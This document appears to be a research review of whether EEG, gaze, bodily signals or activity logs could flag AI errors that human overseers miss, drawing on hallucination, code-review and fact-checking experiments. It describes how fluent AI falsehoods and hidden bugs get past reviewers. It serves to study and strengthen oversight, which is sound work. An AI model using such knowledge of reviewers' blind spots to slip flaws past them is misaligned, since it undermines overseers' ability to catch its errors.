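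The US government's case study, *INSTINCT challenge*, explains the scoring rules, which help in judging the size of the improvement. Most volunteers kept their promises, so a program could have scored highly on plain accuracy by always predicting honesty. The organisers instead used d′ (d-prime), which measures how many standard deviations separate a program's scores for kept and broken promises. They set the minimum for a prize at 0.7, based on the agency's own analysis.

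If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 0.7 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69. The 15 per cent improvement presumably refers to d′, which would put the winner at a d′ of about 0.8 and an AUC of about 0.71. That is better than guessing, but the gain in AUC is much smaller than 15 per cent.

Of the 39 entries, seven or eight (the two accounts differ) beat the threshold on the public leaderboard data, but only one maintained its performance on data the organisers had held back. With that many finalists, luck could have contributed to the winner's score, which might have been lower on another set of data.

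The larger problem is that the contest did not test whether the body registers deception that the person misses. A volunteer who consciously doubted their partner might also take longer to respond and have a different heart rate. The program would have needed to beat the volunteers' own predictions to show this, but the organisers compared it only with their earlier analysis.

Lukos, Yanagi and colleagues (2016), in *Test and Evaluation of TRUST*, examined another experiment from the programme's first phase, in which pairs of people decided whether to trust each other and their choices determined how much money they received. The researchers measured EEG, heart activity, skin conductance and two hormones, and analysed each signal in three ways: unadjusted, with its resting value subtracted, and divided by its resting value. They found some significant changes, but these were too inconsistent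 across signals, predictions and methods of analysis to be the basis for an alarm.

### Errors that readers don't notice

People can miss a false statement even when they know the facts that contradict it. In the Moses illusion, people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson, who warned participants that some questions might be distorted. Participants still answered 52.3 per cent of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, even though they knew the correct facts. When the researchers put Moses at the start of a sentence and asked whether the sentence was true, the rate fell to 26.5 per cent.

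The usual explanation is that people don't work out the full meaning of every sentence. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* describes them as settling for a "good enough" version and answering automatically. Moses fits well enough because he, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure.

This is the most promising case for a sensor, because the reader has the correct fact in memory. Part of the brain might register the mismatch even though the reader answers "two". The obvious signal to check is the N400, an EEG response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word doesn't fit its context. *Category Mistakes Electrified* gives the classic example of someone who spreads warm bread with socks. The response doesn't strictly require awareness, since according to *Measuring brand association strength with EEG*, a mismatch can produce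 an N400 even when the first of two words appears too briefly for people to be aware of it.

But false statements can seem ordinary. Anyone who knows the language finds "socks" unexpected after "warm bread", but "Moses" fits in a question about the Ark, and "the trial enrolled 412 patients" would read normally even if the real number were 214. The brain can register this kind of error only by comparing the sentence with a particular fact, and a fooled reader may have skipped that comparison.

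Eye movements have a similar weakness. When readers first reach a word that clearly doesn't make sense in its sentence, they look at it longer. In earlier research, words that were merely implausible did not have this immediate effect and only increased the total time spent on the word, according to *Semantic anomaly detection in school-aged children during natural sentence reading*. A fluent AI error may seem plausible, so it might not produce even the later effect.

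### EEG while reading an AI's false descriptions

*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of hidden detection in AI oversight. A hallucination here is a fluent but false statement by an AI model. The researchers had a model describe photographs and selected 60 descriptions that contained errors about which objects were present, how they were related, or their number, state or actions. They took one false sentence and one accurate one from each description, for a total of 120.

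Twenty-seven people looked at each photograph for six seconds. One second after it disappeared, a sentence appeared one word at a time, at 750 milliseconds a word. Participants then answered whether the sentence matched the photograph, and were right 84 per cent of the time. The researchers used EEG to compare responses to three kinds of word: words that made a sentence false and were recognised as false by the participant, words that made a sentence false but were missed, and words from accurate sentences that the participant correctly accepted.

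Zhu and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to tell these apart. The table gives the range of AUCs that the three achieved.

| Comparison | Single words, same person | Single words, cross-person | Whole sentences, same person | Whole sentences, cross-person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised errors and accurate text | 0.91–0.94 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Missed errors and accurate text | 0.49–0.53 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.54–0.57 |
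| Recognised errors and missed errors | 0.49–0.55 | 0.46–0.54 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.47–0.50 |

The result in the first row is impressive. Even in cross-person tests, EEG separated recognised errors from accurate text far better than gaze or faces revealed disagreement in the caption experiment by Selim and colleagues. However, participants were looking for errors, and the brain responds strongly to events a person has been waiting for.

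The second row is the most relevant to fooled overseers because it covers errors that participants missed. None of the classifiers' scores for distinguishing these errors from accurate text differed reliably from guessing. Zhu and colleagues conclude that deceptive hallucinations may deceive people at the neural as well as the behavioural level.

Missed errors may well look just like accurate text to the brain, but the third row shows that the classifiers can't establish this. If it were true, they should be able to tell missed errors from recognised errors as well as they tell accurate text from recognised errors, with an AUC of up to 0.94. They scored about 0.5 on that comparison too. Taken literally, these results would mean that missed errors look like both accurate text and recognised errors, even though the classifiers could tell those two apart.

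A mixture of two kinds of missed error would not explain this. Suppose half the missed errors produced the same EEG as recognised errors, perhaps because people noticed the error but pressed the wrong key, and the other half produced the same EEG as accurate text. A classifier that separates recognised errors from accurate text with an AUC of 0.94 would then score 0.72 (halfway between 0.5 and 0.94) when separating missed errors from either group. Changing the mixture would raise one score and lower the other by the same amount, so the two would always add up to 1.44. For single words within one person, the best scores in the second and third rows add up to only 1.08.

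The likely reason is that there were too few missed errors to learn from. Participants recognised between 86 and 91 per cent of the errors, depending on the type, so each person probably missed only about seven of the 60. A classifier trained on one person therefore had only six or seven examples of a missed error to learn from, and the classifiers for single words used 760 numbers to describe each word. Most of the classifiers ended up almost never labelling anything as a missed error.

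The cross-person classifiers had more data, perhaps 180 missed errors from 26 people, but still could not distinguish missed errors from recognised ones. Since those almost certainly differ, the classifiers' failure to distinguish missed errors from accurate text is weak evidence that there is no difference.

The averaged EEG responses are somewhat better evidence, because averaging doesn't require a classifier to learn anything. Zhu and colleagues compared responses to missed errors and accurate text in seven regions of the head and four periods after the word appeared, and none of the 28 comparisons was significant. Recognised errors did produce stronger responses than missed ones in a few places, first within 300 milliseconds, which the researchers link to attention, and again after about 600 milliseconds, which they link to re-evaluating the sentence.

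The researchers estimate that with 27 people they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, and they conclude that no medium or large difference exists. This is too confident, because by the usual two-sided calculation 27 people give that chance only for differences of about 0.56 standard deviations, and even then there is a 20 per cent chance of missing the difference. The averages for missed errors were also noisy. Noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so an average of seven has almost three times as much noise as an average of 53. The researchers could easily have failed to detect a small or brief reaction to missed errors.

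Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may subconsciously register the conflict in an error even when they judge it wrongly, because the N400 did not differ significantly between missed and recognised errors. But a non-significant result is weak evidence for this. The corrected p-value for that difference was 0.057 in five of the seven regions, just short of the usual threshold for significance. For the difference between missed errors and accurate text, it was about 0.90 in six of the seven. Both comparisons use the same noisy averages for missed errors, so they should be about equally able to detect a difference. If anything, the N400 for missed errors looked more like the response to accurate text than the response to recognised errors.

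The classifier that separates recognised errors from accurate text had plenty of examples and works well, so Zhu and colleagues could run it on the missed errors without retraining it, though they do not report doing so. If it scored the missed errors the same as accurate text, that would be decent evidence that the brain had not reacted to them. If it scored them between accurate text and recognised errors, some of them probably did produce a reaction. A new experiment could also use harder errors, so that people missed half of them instead of one in nine.

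If the researchers are right that missed errors do not trigger the brain's usual error response, that would partly explain how people are fooled. It would not help anyone build an alarm, because accurate sentences do not trigger the response either, so an EEG monitor would not go off in either case.

Zhu and colleagues also report that EEG detected hallucinations better than four automatic methods did, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.85 to 0.89. They attribute this partly to averaging the responses of all 27 participants. The result therefore compares software with a panel of 27 people, and the panel's yes-or-no answers might have worked as well as its EEG.

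### Phishing emails

Phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to obtain money or passwords, are a useful comparison because they deceive people through text alone. *Eye Tracking Study to Analyze Context Encoding During Phishing Decision Making* (Xu and Rajivan, 2026) recorded the eye movements of 48 students as each handled 50 emails on behalf of a fictional person. The researchers told the students only that the study was about managing email, so most of them presumably weren't on guard for phishing.

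Students were more likely to respond to an email if their first fixation on it was longer, if they made more saccades, and if their pupils were narrower. Since pupils narrow with mental fatigue, Xu and Rajivan infer that tired people are more likely to fall for phishing.

The data don't really support this. The eye measures predicted whether students responded to *any* email, including legitimate ones that deserved a response. People who decide to answer an email probably read more of it, which would explain the extra saccades. To find a trace of deception, the researchers would have to compare eye measures for the phishing emails and the genuine emails that students responded to, and they do not report that comparison. Another result also weakens the researchers' explanation. To tire them out, half the students were first given 20 puzzles to solve, while the other half solved only two, and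 this made no significant difference to how well they told phishing from other emails.

Some researchers have asked whether people who perceive their own bodies well are harder to fool. In *Interoceptive Accuracy Enhances Deception Detection in Older Adults*, Heemskerk, Lin and colleagues measured how accurately younger and older adults perceived their own heartbeat, then tested them on videos of liars and on phishing emails. They found a benefit in older adults. The emails are the most interesting part because they have no face or voice for the body to react to. But people who sense their heartbeat well may also be more attentive or healthier, and either could help them spot a fake email. In an experiment described by Spektrum der Wissenschaft, students who perceived their heartbeat accurately had stronger blood vessel reactions to lies but were no better at detecting them.

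### Which flaws could leave a trace

Whether a sensor could detect a deception that the overseer misses depends on how the overseer was fooled. Suppose an AI summarises a drug trial and writes that it enrolled 412 patients, when the figure in the original article is 214. A reviewer might approve this summary for several reasons.

The reviewer may notice that 412 isn't the number they remember, assume that it includes a later group of patients, and move on. They would have been at least briefly aware of the mismatch, so the EEG might show something like the response to a recognised error, and the eye tracker might show a long look at the number or a return to the article. Zhu and colleagues' experiment can't show how often this happens or what signals accompany it, because a participant who noticed a false word but then decided it was right would have counted as having missed it.

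If a system detected such a trace, it could ask the reviewer to look at the number again. But the trace would indicate surprise rather than falsehood, so a reviewer who misremembers the article as saying 412 might react only to the correct number.

The reviewer may instead have read 214 a minute earlier, still remember it, and read past 412 without noticing the error, as people do with the Moses question. Hidden detection would be most valuable in this case, because the reviewer has the information needed to find the error, but this case also has the least evidence. If the brain automatically compares the two numbers, a sensitive enough recording might show a small N400 even though the reviewer never becomes aware of the mismatch. If the reading was only "good enough", the brain never compared them, so there would be no mismatch response to record.

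Or the reviewer may never have looked at the number of patients in the article. An eye tracker can often detect this skipped check, whether or not the summary is correct. Some of the misses in the EEG experiment may have had a similar cause. A participant who had not counted the birds in a photograph before it disappeared had no memory of the number to contradict a sentence that got it wrong.

Finally, the reviewer may lack the knowledge to see the flaw. Suppose the numbers are right, but the trial used a statistical test that isn't valid for its data, and the reviewer has never learned when that test applies. They can read the sentence several times with full attention and find nothing wrong. Their brain can't distinguish a valid test from an invalid one, consciously or otherwise, so it produces no reaction to the flaw for a sensor to record.

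The only exception is a deception that comes with some other cue. A nervous salesman can make a customer uneasy about a contract that the customer doesn't understand, which is roughly what ten Brinke and colleagues have in mind. An AI's summary offers a similar cue only if its false statements read differently from its true ones, for example by being vaguer. In that case, a program could look for the difference in the text without measuring the reviewer.

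## What do the signals show when people check AI outputs?

Two recent experiments recorded people's eye movements or bodily signals while they checked an AI's work, and also established whether their verdicts were right. In a coding experiment, heart and breathing measures did not distinguish the bugs people fixed from the bugs they missed, and gaze distinguished them only unreliably. In a fact-checking experiment, eye movements and pupil size were at best weak evidence of whether a decision was right. Records of behaviour, such as how long people worked and which tests they ran, were more informative. But even these records mostly show when someone has done little checking, and a person can do little checking without being fooled.

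### Bugs that passed the automatic checks

The billing bug that ignored refunds comes from the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Each of the 36 participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with an obvious bug for another, and code with a hidden bug for the third. Automatic checks caught the obvious bugs but not the hidden ones. Participants had to run these checks before handing over their work, and were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had turned out.

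Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden bugs, and success varied widely by bug. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing code, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that was supposed to merge overlapping classes. It also merged back-to-back classes, so a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 in the same room became one. People spent longer than average on the timetable program, and their confidence was close to average. The difference in success between these two tasks came from the code, which a sensor on the reviewer doesn't measure.

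More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden bugs. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. An employer could learn a reviewer's skill level from a short form.

### Comparing fixed and missed bugs

| Measure | Fixed bugs | Missed bugs | Did it separate them? |
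|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first round (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.12 | No |
| Confidence, second round (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.94 | No |
| Self-rated thoroughness (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.49 | Somewhat |
| Heart and breathing | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 | Not reliably |
| Time on task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes | Yes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% | Yes |

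Low confidence was a poor warning of a missed bug. Sending every solution with a confidence rating of 3 or below to a second reviewer would have caught only nine of the 43 missed bugs. After seeing their first-round results, people fixed 51 per cent of the hidden bugs in the second round, up from 28 per cent in the first, but their calibration did not noticeably improve.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked the code distinguished fixed bugs from missed ones better than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden bug and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the bug. But they gave the rating after each task, and finding a bug probably makes people feel they were thorough.

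The watch's heart and breathing measures did not differ between fixed and missed bugs, or between correct code, hidden bugs and obvious bugs. Participants could hardly have overlooked the obvious bugs, because the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Since the measures did not respond even to these, their lack of response to missed bugs is weak evidence that the body did not react.

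One likely reason is that the researchers averaged each measure over a whole task, which would hide a reaction lasting a few seconds. Arousal also fell gradually over the session as people settled in, much as heart rate did in the workload experiment that Brouwer and colleagues describe.

The gaze results illustrate why a detector has to work within a person as well as across a group. Across all 71 cases, people made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed the bug than when they missed it. But the 16 people who fixed one bug and missed the other made about seven *more* fixations per minute on the one they fixed.

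Both results can be true if people who find more bugs also tend to make fewer fixations per minute. Suppose a skilled reviewer makes 140 fixations a minute when missing a bug and 147 when fixing one, while a weaker reviewer makes 170 and 177. If the skilled reviewer fixes most of the bugs that get fixed, the average rate for fixed bugs can be lower than for missed ones, even though each person's rate rises when they fix one. A detector trained on the group would associate a low rate with fixing the bug, so it would misclassify changes within each reviewer. After Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for time on task and other factors, the relation between a person's fixation rate and fixing the bug was too uncertain to rely on.

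These were general rates of eye movement, so the result doesn't count against using gaze more narrowly to show that a reviewer never looked at a particular line, such as the one that handles refunds.

### How much time and pauses reveal

Time on task separated the outcomes far better than gaze did, but it includes time spent repairing the bug. Someone who finds the bug has to change the code or ask the agent to change it, then rerun the checks, while someone who misses it can hand the work over straight away. Some of the five-minute difference therefore results from finding the bug and could not be used to predict whether someone will find it.

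A fixed time limit would also work badly across tasks. Of the six tasks, people spent the least time on the billing task, an average of 6.1 minutes, and fixed it most often. They spent 8.7 minutes on the timetable task and almost always missed the bug. A reviewer's time is more informative when compared with other people's time on the same task or the reviewer's usual time on similar tasks.

The pauses in typing add little evidence beyond the extra time taken by people who fixed the bug. Multiplying the averages suggests that these people spent about 4.1 minutes typing and 6.7 minutes not typing, compared with about 3.3 and 2.5 minutes for people who missed it. Pauses therefore made up more than four of the five extra minutes.

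People may have used these pauses to read the code, reread the requirements or think of cases that might fail. They may also have been waiting for the agent. Other keyboard and cursor measures, including typing speed, deletions and cursor movement, did not distinguish between the outcomes. The amount of typing and cursor activity would therefore have been a poor measure of how carefully people were checking.

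The difference in pauses was still large, at 1.29 standard deviations. If the measurements followed bell curves of equal width, this would correspond to an AUC of about 0.82. That figure doesn't come from a cross-person test, and the pause measure has the same problem of including time spent on repairs. But the pause data come from an ordinary activity log, which costs much less to collect than eye-movement or heartbeat data.

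An alarm would also have to make a harder distinction than the one in the table. When a reviewer is about to approve some code, the alarm has to distinguish a missed bug from correct code, and the reviewer might accept either after five minutes and a few pauses. A short review time can suggest that the check was cursory, but it can't show whether the code contained a bug.

Another clue that is easy to collect is how recently the agent has visibly failed. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One success may have been enough to make people relax. The second group contained only six people, and the two groups faced different mixtures of tasks. The difference in fix rates remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

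### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues read participants' messages to the agent and the tests they wrote, then worked out where each attempt had gone wrong. The 43 misses break down as follows:

| What the participant did | Missed bugs |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Did generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the bug | 5 |
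| Produced evidence of the bug but misunderstood it | 5 |
| Recognised the bug but did not fix it | 4 |

Generic checking was by far the most common failure. Some participants reran an example that the code already handled correctly, or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. One participant said they assumed the solution was correct once the tests and the required check had passed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that experienced developers take the same shortcut.

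Body sensors are poorly suited to detecting this failure. Suppose two reviewers run the supplied billing example, one on correct code and the other on code that ignores refunds. The example contains no refund, so both see the right total, and both may feel relieved and move on. Their bodies have no difference to react to unless the second reviewer reads the faulty line and half-notices something odd.

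The same applies to a reviewer who tests for the wrong risk. In the billing task, someone might carefully test a cancelled charge and see that the code handles it properly. Their signals could accurately show effort and concentration, even though they haven't tested a refund.

An activity log records what the reviewer tested. The task brief required the code to handle approved charges, refunds and cancellations, so a monitoring program could compare that list with the reviewer's tests and report that none included a refund. It could do this without determining whether the code had a bug or what the reviewer was feeling. However, it would need a clear list of requirements, which real software projects often lack. It would also fail to count a check of the refund logic that the reviewer did by reading the code.

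A sensor is more likely to have helped with the five people who misunderstood their evidence, since the wrong output was on their screen. If it briefly puzzled them, they might have looked at it for longer or returned to the brief. But someone who believes a balance of $50 is right when it should be zero has no reason to be surprised. The log is again more direct, because it contains the test and its output, which a colleague or a second program could examine. The last four people already knew about the bug, so detecting their awareness of it would have added nothing.

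The improvement in the second round also came from the content of the checks. About 92 per cent of attempts in the first round and 91 per cent in the second went beyond the compulsory check. The share that produced evidence of the bug rose from 42 to 57 per cent, and the share in which people recognised it rose from 31 to 54 per cent. A system that only counted checks would have recorded almost no change, even though the fix rate nearly doubled.

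The experiment is an imperfect model of professional work. The programs were short, the researchers planted the bugs, and one participant said the low stakes reduced their effort. People reviewing code that handles real money might test it more carefully, and they would also have much more code to read.

### When most decisions are right anyway

The fact-checking experiment by Sun and colleagues (2026) seems at first more encouraging for gaze. Each participant judged 12 claims after reading supporting evidence. They had no help on four claims, correct AI advice on four, and incorrect AI advice in the same style on four. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on gaze and pupil data to predict whether a decision would be right, and tested them across participants.

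Six of the seven reached an accuracy of 78 or 79 per cent when the researchers pooled the three conditions. Always predicting "correct" would have worked equally well, because about that share of participants' decisions were correct. The researchers nonetheless conclude that eye tracking carries robust information about whether a decision is correct.

The F1 scores are no more convincing. A program that always predicts "correct" is right 79 per cent of the time and finds every correct decision, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.79 × 1 / (0.79 + 1), or 0.88. The same six classifiers all scored 0.88. They might not have behaved exactly like this program, but neither score shows that they did better.

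AUC is a fairer measure here because a classifier that always gives the same answer scores only 0.5. The seven classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.62. One with 79 per cent accuracy had an AUC of 0.49, while another with only 57 per cent accuracy had an AUC of 0.59, meaning it was better at ranking right decisions above wrong ones.

Classifiers did at least as well with questionnaire answers as with eye-tracking data. Before the experiment, participants answered questions about their background, their knowledge and experience of AI, and how readily they trust technology. Classifiers that used only these answers had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.64. Adding the eye data raised the best AUC slightly, to 0.66. A person's questionnaire answers are the same for every decision, so they can help identify who makes more mistakes but not which decisions are mistakes.

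The three conditions show a more basic obstacle to using this experiment to study deception:

| | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Reported mental load (1–7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| AUC from eye data | 0.41–0.61 | 0.43–0.55 | 0.46–0.61 |

Incorrect advice did not make people less accurate. The small differences in accuracy were not statistically reliable, and participants' answers to a separate question showed that they could generally tell incorrect advice from correct advice. Each claim was either true or false, so everyone who gave a wrong answer after incorrect advice had agreed with that advice. But this happened only about 18 per cent of the time, and people were wrong 22 per cent of the time with no advice, so most of those who agreed with incorrect advice might have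 made the same mistake without the AI.

The eye data showed that people looked more at the evidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and took longer to move on to the rating questions, perhaps because they had noticed the conflict and were checking it. In the EEG study of false picture descriptions, the clear signals also came from errors that people recognised. An alarm would need to detect people who accepted bad advice that they would otherwise have rejected, but the eye-tracking experiment doesn't show that anyone did.

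Incorrect advice can mislead people in other tasks. In an experiment on tutoring decisions reported in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants who saw incorrect AI suggestions made more wrong decisions than a control group without AI. When participants saw only the AI's label for an answer and that label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and online crowd workers 76 per cent. An eye-tracking experiment with similarly persuasive errors would provide data on many more misled people.

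### Trust in health information

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), with the same lead author as the fact-checking experiment, measured how much people trusted answers rather than how accurately they judged them. Forty people each read 12 answers to health questions, some by human professionals and some by the language model GPT-4. The researchers labelled half of the answers as human and half as AI, regardless of who had written them. They recorded participants' gaze, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature, and asked them to rate their trust in each answer.

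Participants trusted the AI's answers slightly more than the human ones, but trusted any answer slightly less if it had an AI label. None of the bodily measures correlated significantly with their trust ratings. In a cross-person test, the best of ten classifiers using gaze alone separated high from low trust with 73 per cent accuracy. When the bodily signals were added, the best accuracy was 72 per cent.

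The bodily signals did help when the researchers predicted the trust score itself. Their best model explained 25 per cent of the variation using gaze alone, 19 per cent using bodily signals alone and 35 per cent using both. The bodily signals may therefore contain some information about trust that gaze doesn't, even though no single bodily measure tracked trust.

But some of the gaze data came from the area of the screen where people filled in the trust questionnaire. Participants who reported lower trust looked around that area more, perhaps because they found the questions harder to answer. A supervisor who didn't want to ask about trust would not have those eye movements to analyse. Asking people whether they were familiar with the health question was much simpler and also worked well. Those who said they were familiar with it tended to trust the answer more.

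The effects of the AI label show how easily an analyst can over-interpret bodily signals. Heart-rate variability was higher when people read answers with an AI label, which the researchers interpret as lower arousal. Skin temperature was also higher, which they interpret as possible stress or higher arousal. In their lie-detection research, however, ten Brinke and colleagues treated cooler fingers as the sign of threat.

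Chance could reasonably explain both effects. The researchers ran 18 tests on the bodily measures without correcting for the number of tests, and three had p-values below 0.05. About one of the 18 would be expected to fall below 0.05 even if the signals did not respond to anything, and none of the three would remain significant after a strict correction.

The experiment can't show whether signals reveal misplaced trust, because the researchers tried to remove AI answers that didn't deserve trust. Two of them compared every AI answer with the corresponding human answer and kept only those they both approved, so participants who trusted an AI answer were usually right to. To detect that someone had been fooled, a system would need evidence both that the person trusted the answer and that the answer was false.

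### The effort of checking

Signals may be more useful for showing how hard people work when they check AI outputs, but even for this, timing how quickly they press a button may be enough. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java code, three of them with help from the chatbot Gemini. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and students pressed a button on their thumb when they felt it. People respond more slowly when the main task takes up more of their attention.

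Students' responses were 11.2 per cent slower when they used AI, but they did not rate those tasks as more demanding. They scored about the same on a quiz testing their understanding of the code, averaging 3.22 out of 4 after using AI and 3.23 without it. Most scores were high, so the quiz may have been too easy to show a benefit.

Typing could also have delayed the button presses, so White and colleagues excluded the periods when students typed. Responses were still 6.9 per cent slower during the quiz, when the AI was gone and nobody typed in either condition, which makes a purely physical explanation less likely.

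The method is much cheaper than EEG or eye tracking and doesn't depend on the lighting. But pressing a button every few seconds adds another task and would be intolerable over a working day. Slow responses also show only that people are busy. A student absorbed in a wrong explanation could respond as slowly as one carefully checking the code against it, and about a quarter of the students reported letting the AI's explanations replace reading the code.

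The students' ratings did not reflect the extra load, but some professionals are aware of it. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), software practitioners described working harder because they were accountable for what the AI produced. One said they had to go through the results line by line. The students' experience may have differed partly because they would not have to answer for the code later.

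Fan, Liu and colleagues tried to measure this burden, which they call verification load, from the activity log. According to CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, a review of their paper, 60 people did three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI to three ways of using the same AI model. Their index combined failures, the time before people first ran their code, the amount of code they rewrote, pauses, and switches between activities.

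AI assistance lowered people's workload, made them faster and improved their code. This doesn't necessarily contradict the slower responses in the Java experiment, because an assistant can save people effort when they write code but gives them more to read when their only task is reading it.

Stress and fatigue still increased from task to task, and verification load statistically explained part of the increase. This suggests that checking tires people but doesn't prove it, because the researchers controlled how people used the AI, not how much verification load they experienced. Tired people may also make more mistakes and pause more often, which would raise the index even if checking had not caused the tiredness.

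Pauses are particularly hard to interpret. They are part of the burden measured by the index, which is associated with stress and fatigue, but people who paused more in the hidden-bug experiment were more likely to fix the bug. Careful reading could explain both findings, because it helps people find errors but also tires them. If a manager used the index to reduce pauses, reviewers might be less tired but miss more bugs.

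## How accurate would an alarm have to be to help?

An alarm can be worth having even if 98 of every 100 alerts are false. Whether it helps depends on how rare missed errors are, how much effort a second check takes, and how well the alarm picks out errors the overseer missed rather than errors in general. A detector's published accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will help, and that accuracy usually falls when the detector is used on new people or on another day.

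### A worked example

Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are flawed. The overseer catches 40 of the flaws, about the same share as participants fixed in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The other 60 get through, along with all 9,900 sound outputs. (The flaw rate of 1 per cent is an assumption, and so is the overseer's perfect record on sound outputs.)

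An alarm then uses the overseer's signals to score each of the 9,960 approvals. With a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent, it flags 42 of the missed errors and 1,980 of the sound outputs, so only about 2 per cent of its 2,022 flags are correct.

The alarm's value depends on how much it improves on what a second reviewer would find without it. Among 2,022 approvals chosen at random, about 12 would contain a missed error, so the alarm gives the second reviewer about three and a half times as many missed errors for the same amount of work. When missed errors are rare, this multiple is roughly the alarm's sensitivity divided by the share of sound outputs it flags, here 0.70 / 0.20.

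Now suppose the alarm is no better than chance at detecting missed errors, so that it flags 20 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the sound outputs. It then flags 12 missed errors and 1,980 sound outputs. A random sample of 1,992 approvals would also contain about 12 missed errors, so the employer could do as well without paying for sensors.

The first alarm is also more accurate than any that researchers have shown for errors of judgement. Its AUC is about 0.83 if its scores follow bell curves of equal width. The best eye-tracking classifier in the fact-checking experiment by Sun and colleagues reached 0.62, which on the same assumption corresponds to a sensitivity of about 34 per cent at a specificity of 80 per cent. An alarm that accurate would flag about 20 of the 60 missed errors, compared with 12 for a random alarm with the same specificity.

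### Counting only the errors that got through

Researchers have to measure an alarm's sensitivity only on errors that the overseer missed. If they include errors that the overseer caught, the alarm can score well by detecting problems that the overseer has already dealt with. In the experiment on AI descriptions of photographs, EEG classifiers detected the errors that readers recognised but did no better than chance on the errors that readers missed.

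Suppose an alarm flags 90 per cent of the errors an overseer catches, 20 per cent of the errors the overseer misses and 20 per cent of sound outputs. If the overseer catches 40 of 100 errors and misses 60, the alarm flags 36 + 12 = 48 of the 100. With a pooled sensitivity of 48 per cent, it looks more than twice as good as random rechecking, but it is no better than random on the missed errors, which are the ones that matter. If a more skilled overseer caught 90 of the 100 errors, the pooled sensitivity would rise to 83 per cent without any improvement in the alarm.

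### Rarer flaws and imperfect second reviewers

The next table keeps the alarm at 70 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity, and assumes that the overseer always misses 60 per cent of the flaws.

| Flawed outputs in 10,000 | Missed errors flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Share of alarms that are right | Missed errors in a random recheck of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,100 | 1,000 | 68% | 1,163 |
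| 1,000 | 420 | 1,800 | 19% | 139 |
| 100 | 42 | 1,980 | 2.1% | 12 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,998 | 0.2% | 1 |

The top row resembles a typical experiment. Selim and colleagues, for example, put an error in half of their captions so that classifiers would have enough examples of disagreement to learn from. That is sensible for training, but if errors are much rarer at work, an alarm whose warnings are right two times in three in the laboratory could be right one time in 50 there, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

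The second reviewer will miss some errors too. If they catch 40 per cent of flaws, they find about 17 of the 42 flagged errors, compared with 5 of the 12 in a random recheck. The alarm keeps its relative advantage, but 2,022 extra checks raise the number of flaws caught from 40 to only 57.

A catch rate of 40 per cent may be too optimistic, because flaws that survive one review are probably harder to find than average. Nearly everyone in the coding experiment missed the timetable bug, for example, and a second reviewer with similar skills would probably miss it too. But an alarm that responds to tiredness or skipped checks would mostly flag flaws that the first reviewer missed through inattention, and a fresh reviewer has a better chance of finding those.

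Second reviewers can also reject sound work. If they wrongly reject 1 per cent of the 1,980 sound outputs, they make about 20 mistakes, more than the 17 errors they find. The rate can be far higher when the second reviewer is an AI. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test on scientific code with 65 planted defects and 69 changes with no planted defect. The system's checks stopped 64 of the defects, but its AI reviewer also rejected 40 of the other changes, mostly because it judged their tests incomplete. Most of these objections identified real weaknesses, so some apparent false alarms may reflect flaws that nobody planted.

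### What a second check is worth

Whether 2 per cent is good enough depends on the cost of a recheck. Suppose each flaw that gets through costs $1,000 and the second reviewer catches 40 per cent of the flaws in the outputs they recheck. Rechecking a flagged output then saves $8.30 on average (0.0208 × 0.4 × $1,000). Rechecking an unflagged one saves about $0.90, because only 18 of the 7,938 unflagged approvals contain a flaw.

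If a recheck costs $5, the employer should recheck only the flagged outputs, and the alarm is useful. If it costs 50 cents, they should recheck everything and don't need the alarm. If it costs $20, at least one alarm in 20 would have to be right to justify the rechecks, and this alarm isn't that accurate. If its sensitivity stayed at 70 per cent, its specificity would have to rise from 80 to about 92 per cent.

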